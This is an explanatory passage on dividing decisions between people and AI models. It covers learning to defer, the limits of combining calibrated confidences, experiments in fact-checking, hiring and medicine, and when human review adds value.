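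Automation also frees the person for other work. If a person is never more than 10 percentage points more accurate than the AI on any task, and an hour of freed time is worth as much elsewhere as those 10 points, the person should never do a task alone. Fügener and colleagues also simulated moving freed time to harder cases, using people's recorded answers to 100 image questions. With enough staff for one person per image, the best plan automated the 64 images the AI was most certain about, assigned one person with advice to each of 16 others, and assigned a group of four or five to each of the remaining 20. This plan was 19.5 percentage points more accurate than using one unaided person per image, while full automation was 8.9 points more accurate.

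### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, engineers train the router together with the model. They need past cases with the inputs $x$, the outcome label $y$ and the person's own answer $m$. The model's prediction is $h(x)$, and the router $r(x)$ is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if it stays with the model. The share of wrong final decisions is

$$L = E\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y] + r(x)\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\big],$$

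where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This count jumps between 0 and 1, so engineers train on a smoother substitute with the same best solution. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the rule that the router should learn, which is to send a case to the person when

$$P(m = y \mid x) \ge \max_k P(y = k \mid x).$$

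The left side is the person's chance of being right on a case with these inputs, and the right side is the best chance any model could have with the same inputs. A person who has information the model lacks can therefore be the better choice, even when the model is as accurate as its inputs allow.

A model's errors do no harm on cases that the router sends to a person, so training can let the model get worse on those cases in order to improve on the ones it keeps. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) tested this in *Learning to Complement Humans*, using slides of lymph nodes that pathologists had checked for cancer under time pressure. More than two-thirds of the pathologists' errors fell in one group containing 10% of the slides. A model trained separately from its router got 29% of that group wrong, while a jointly trained model got none wrong. It made more errors than the separately trained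 model on another group, where the pathologists were almost perfect. But the combined loss from errors and queries fell by only 2%, and the first group had only about 13 slides.

Joint training helped most when the model was small. In a galaxy-sorting task, it cut the combined loss by an average of 39% for the simplest model and about 9% for larger ones. A small model can't do well on every case, so it matters which ones it gets wrong. A model with enough capacity and data to learn the whole task has less to gain from joint training.

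The most accurate model may also be a poor choice for working with a person, because too many of its answers are too uncertain to accept. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a person who either accepts the model's answer or works out their own. Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and working out the answer deducts half a point but always gives the right one. The person should then accept any answer that is at least 75% likely to be right. Suppose one model has 74% confidence in each of 100 answers and is right on 74 of them. The person redoes them all and earns 50 points. A second model has 100% confidence on 40 cases and is always right on those, but has 50% confidence on the other 60 and is right on half of them, so its overall accuracy is 70%. The person accepts the 40 and redoes the 60, which earns 70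 points.

Bansal and colleagues had less success training such models. Their method usually raised the points expected from the model's probabilities, but on all four real datasets, with both kinds of model they tried, it lowered the points the team would actually have earned. The argument is sound, but a team should check actual results before replacing its most accurate model.

Staff turnover is another obstacle. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) point out that learning to defer needs many answers from every expert, and substantial retraining when the experts change.

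### What confidence alone cannot guarantee

A hospital that has no records of a doctor's and a model's answers on the same cases might get a probability from each and follow the more confident one. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that this rule, and any similar one, can give very poor results.

The theorem covers yes-or-no questions where the goal is to be right as often as possible. It assumes that each party is calibrated, meaning that among the cases to which it gives a 70% chance of "yes", the answer is yes 70% of the time. A combination rule takes only the probabilities and always returns the same answer for the same probabilities. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate party in every possible setting. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same party,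 except where another party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (A tie at exactly 50% can go either way, as long as it always goes the same way.)

An invented set of 150 patients shows what can go wrong:

| Doctor's probability of disease | Model's probability of disease | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 20 | 0 |
| 60% | 30% | 30 | 30 |
| 30% | 60% | 30 | 30 |
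| 30% | 30% | 70 | 0 |

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. For example, of the 50 patients to whom the doctor gives a 60% chance of disease, 30 have it. The doctor and the model each diagnose 100 patients correctly. But when they disagree, the one leaning toward "no disease" is always wrong, even though it is more confident (70% against 60%). Following the more confident one or averaging the two probabilities therefore gives the right answer for only 70 patients.

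The table also shows one way around the theorem. Someone with past records of both parties' answers and the outcomes would notice that patients have the disease exactly when the two disagree, and could get every case right. Learning to defer uses such records. Independent errors also help. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, shows that a majority is more accurate than its members if each is right more than half the time and their errors are unrelated. But if a person and a model have learned from similar cases, their errors may be related.

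The other exception is when one party makes all the decisions and the other overrides only the mistakes it is completely sure about. A 95% probability isn't enough, because it may be far off in exactly the cases where the other party disagrees. The theorem shows that calibration by itself can't rule out failure, not that averaging usually fails. People who say they are certain often aren't calibrated, as the next experiment shows.

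### The fact-checking experiment

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) compare many arrangements without testing each one. They estimate a single curve, $V(x)$, the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after learning that the AI gives it a probability $x$ of being true. An AI deciding alone would be right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. The designer should automate the statements where the AI's chance of being right is higher than $V(x)$ and give people the rest. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the designer chose which statements to show them or how much to reveal.

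In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each from a Wikipedia-based database. They could search the web, and they saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which had no web access. People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%. But when the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

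The second stage tested five arrangements on new participants, including these four:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides where confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides where confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

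The best design was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than full automation. Almost all of this gain came from dividing the statements between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on their share added 0.2 points, which could be chance. The division worked here partly because the researchers had calibrated the AI's probabilities on a large set of labeled statements. But people still spent an average of 20 seconds per statement, counting the automated ones as zero, so each additional correct answer took about 21 minutes of work.

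People underreacted to the AI mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. This breakdown requires stronger assumptions than the main results. The finding also differs from that of the earlier experiment with radiologists, where the problem was distrust of the AI, possibly because professionals know their own abilities better than online participants do.

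Showing people the AI's probability also reduced the three measures of effort by 9% to 11%, but this did little harm to the quality of their own judgments. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as almost certainly true than on those it rated as about equally likely to be true or false. Some of this reduction in effort was probably sensible, since there is less to gain from checking an answer that is almost certainly right.

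### Recommending selectively

Another option is to leave every decision to the person but design the algorithm's advice around what they already know. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested this with 1,083 people who each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants saw the role each applicant wanted, and the algorithm used the applicant's personality type. Either fact alone was enough to get 76% of decisions right. All the engineering applicants were good, but only some of the applicants for sales and for communications were.

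| Algorithm | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 69.5% |
| Most accurate by itself | 76.2% |
| Most accurate for sales and communications | 81.6% |
| Most accurate by itself, silent on two personality types | 78.8% |
| Most accurate for sales and communications, silent on two types | 80.1% |

The algorithm in the third row is designed for people who will hire the engineers whatever it recommends. It differs from the algorithm above it only in recommending that one personality type be rejected. By itself it can't be more accurate than that algorithm, but people did 5.4 points better with it than with the other one. They also did better than either a person or an algorithm could do alone.

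The algorithm that was most accurate by itself also benefited from making no recommendation on some applicants. In theory, the last algorithm in the table was the best, and an ideal user would have made only one mistake in 25 with it, but real participants did no better with it than with the simpler one in the third row. McLaughlin and Spiess could also build these algorithms knowing exactly how role, personality type and ability were related, and participants could see the same information. An employer would have to learn those relationships from data, and would rarely know how good the rejected applicants were.

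### When the model improves

The best arrangement can change when the model is replaced. Agarwal and colleagues used their curve to predict what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026, replaced GPT-4o. With web access, Sol classified 86.4% of statements correctly on its own. The best design would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5%, but the predicted gain in accuracy over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Preventing one error would take roughly 35 reviews instead of 20. If people decided every case with Sol's help, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than with Sol alone.

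These figures are calculated on the assumption that people do equally well on any statement with the same AI probability. Statements that are hard for Sol may also be harder for people, in which case even 0.4 points is an overestimate. Retraining can also shrink the person's contribution, as in the previous section's example.

In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov described a 1998 match in which he and Veselin Topalov could both consult computers. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but the assisted match ended 3–3 because the computers removed his advantage in calculation. In 2005, two American amateurs running three computers won an online tournament that grandmasters with computers had also entered. According to Kasparov, teams of people and machines in that tournament beat even the strongest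 machines playing alone, and the amateurs won because they were skilled at directing and checking their programs.

Chess programs have since become far stronger. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. This suggests that people rarely find winning ideas that their opponents' programs miss, though the evidence is indirect, since perfect play may lead to a draw anyway. Chess is also an unusually easy place to replace a person, because the program has the full position and the player has no private information.

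### When the person changes

People's accuracy varies even within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. They built a router that uses the time and the expert's recent results. They tested it with a simulated expert based on a real image labeler whose accuracy dropped late in the session, and it raised the system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%.

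The router gets the expert's results only on cases it sends to the expert. If it stops sending cases to a tired expert, it has no data to show when that person has recovered. Saketos and colleagues describe a similar problem with the model. The system gets feedback on the model's answers only when an expert reviews the case, so a few lucky early answers could make it stop requesting reviews, and the error would never be corrected. Their algorithm uses a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy, so it requests more reviews while it has little evidence. A simpler safeguard is to keep sending a small random share of cases to the person. Those cases can also supply training data and show whether the person still improves decisions.

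Over months, people who work with a model may lose the skill they need to correct it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied this at four Polish colonoscopy centers that introduced an AI that points out polyps. Doctors still did some examinations without the AI, and the researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

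The result is worrying because all 19 doctors were experienced, but the study can't show that the AI caused the drop. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and patients or working conditions may have changed between the two periods. The number of examinations also rose by about three-quarters after the AI arrived, so doctors may have been more rushed. Three months is too short to tell whether the effect lasts. The study also measured how well doctors find growths by themselves, which isn't quite the same as noticing when an AI has missed one. A trial with the staggered design described earlier would give a better answer.

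Even weak evidence of skill loss matters for an organization that keeps people in case the model fails. It could regularly have them decide cases without the model and measure the results, though those decisions may be worse.

### Reasons to keep a person who adds no accuracy

A test set may contain none of the cases where the person helps most. Suppose a review costs $5, and a disaster costing $200,000 happens once in 10,000 cases. A test of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of including no disasters. If the person would prevent half of the disasters, reviewing every case would save an average of $10 per case, twice the cost of the review. But most tests of this size would show no benefit.

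A person kept to prevent a disaster has to notice it coming. Most of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment didn't notice that their AI was failing. An organization that keeps people for this reason should test them by inserting staged failures into their work and counting how many they catch.

It may also be possible to send people only the unusual cases. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, propose a detector that sends the person any case unlike those in the training data. Models often fail on such cases, and a router trained on the same data has little basis for predicting how badly. But the detector works only if the case looks unusual in the model's inputs, so it would not flag Professor Glotz's broken leg.

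Accountability can be a reason to keep a person even if that person is no more accurate than the model. Someone who loses a job or stays in jail because of a decision can reasonably want a person who will hear objections, give reasons and change the decision if it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues note that the law may also forbid full automation. To provide accountability, the person needs the time, information and authority to disagree with the model. A reviewer who has to approve hundreds of outputs an hour takes the blame for errors without a fair chance to prevent them.

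People also pursue aims that the outcome labels leave out. A doctor may choose a treatment with a slightly lower chance of success because the patient dreads surgery, and a test of accuracy would count that as a mistake. But unrecorded aims aren't always good. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a manager may prefer applicants they get along with, even if those applicants are less likely to do the job well. Asking people to give a reason when they overrule the model would help an organization tell good aims from bad ones.

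In the fact-checking experiment, accuracy was 2.6 points lower when people made every decision than under the best design. An organization can weigh that loss against its other reasons for wanting a person to decide. If it keeps the person in charge, it should usually show them the AI's probability, which made people's decisions more accurate. Showing the probability as one of three levels, like a traffic light, worked equally well.
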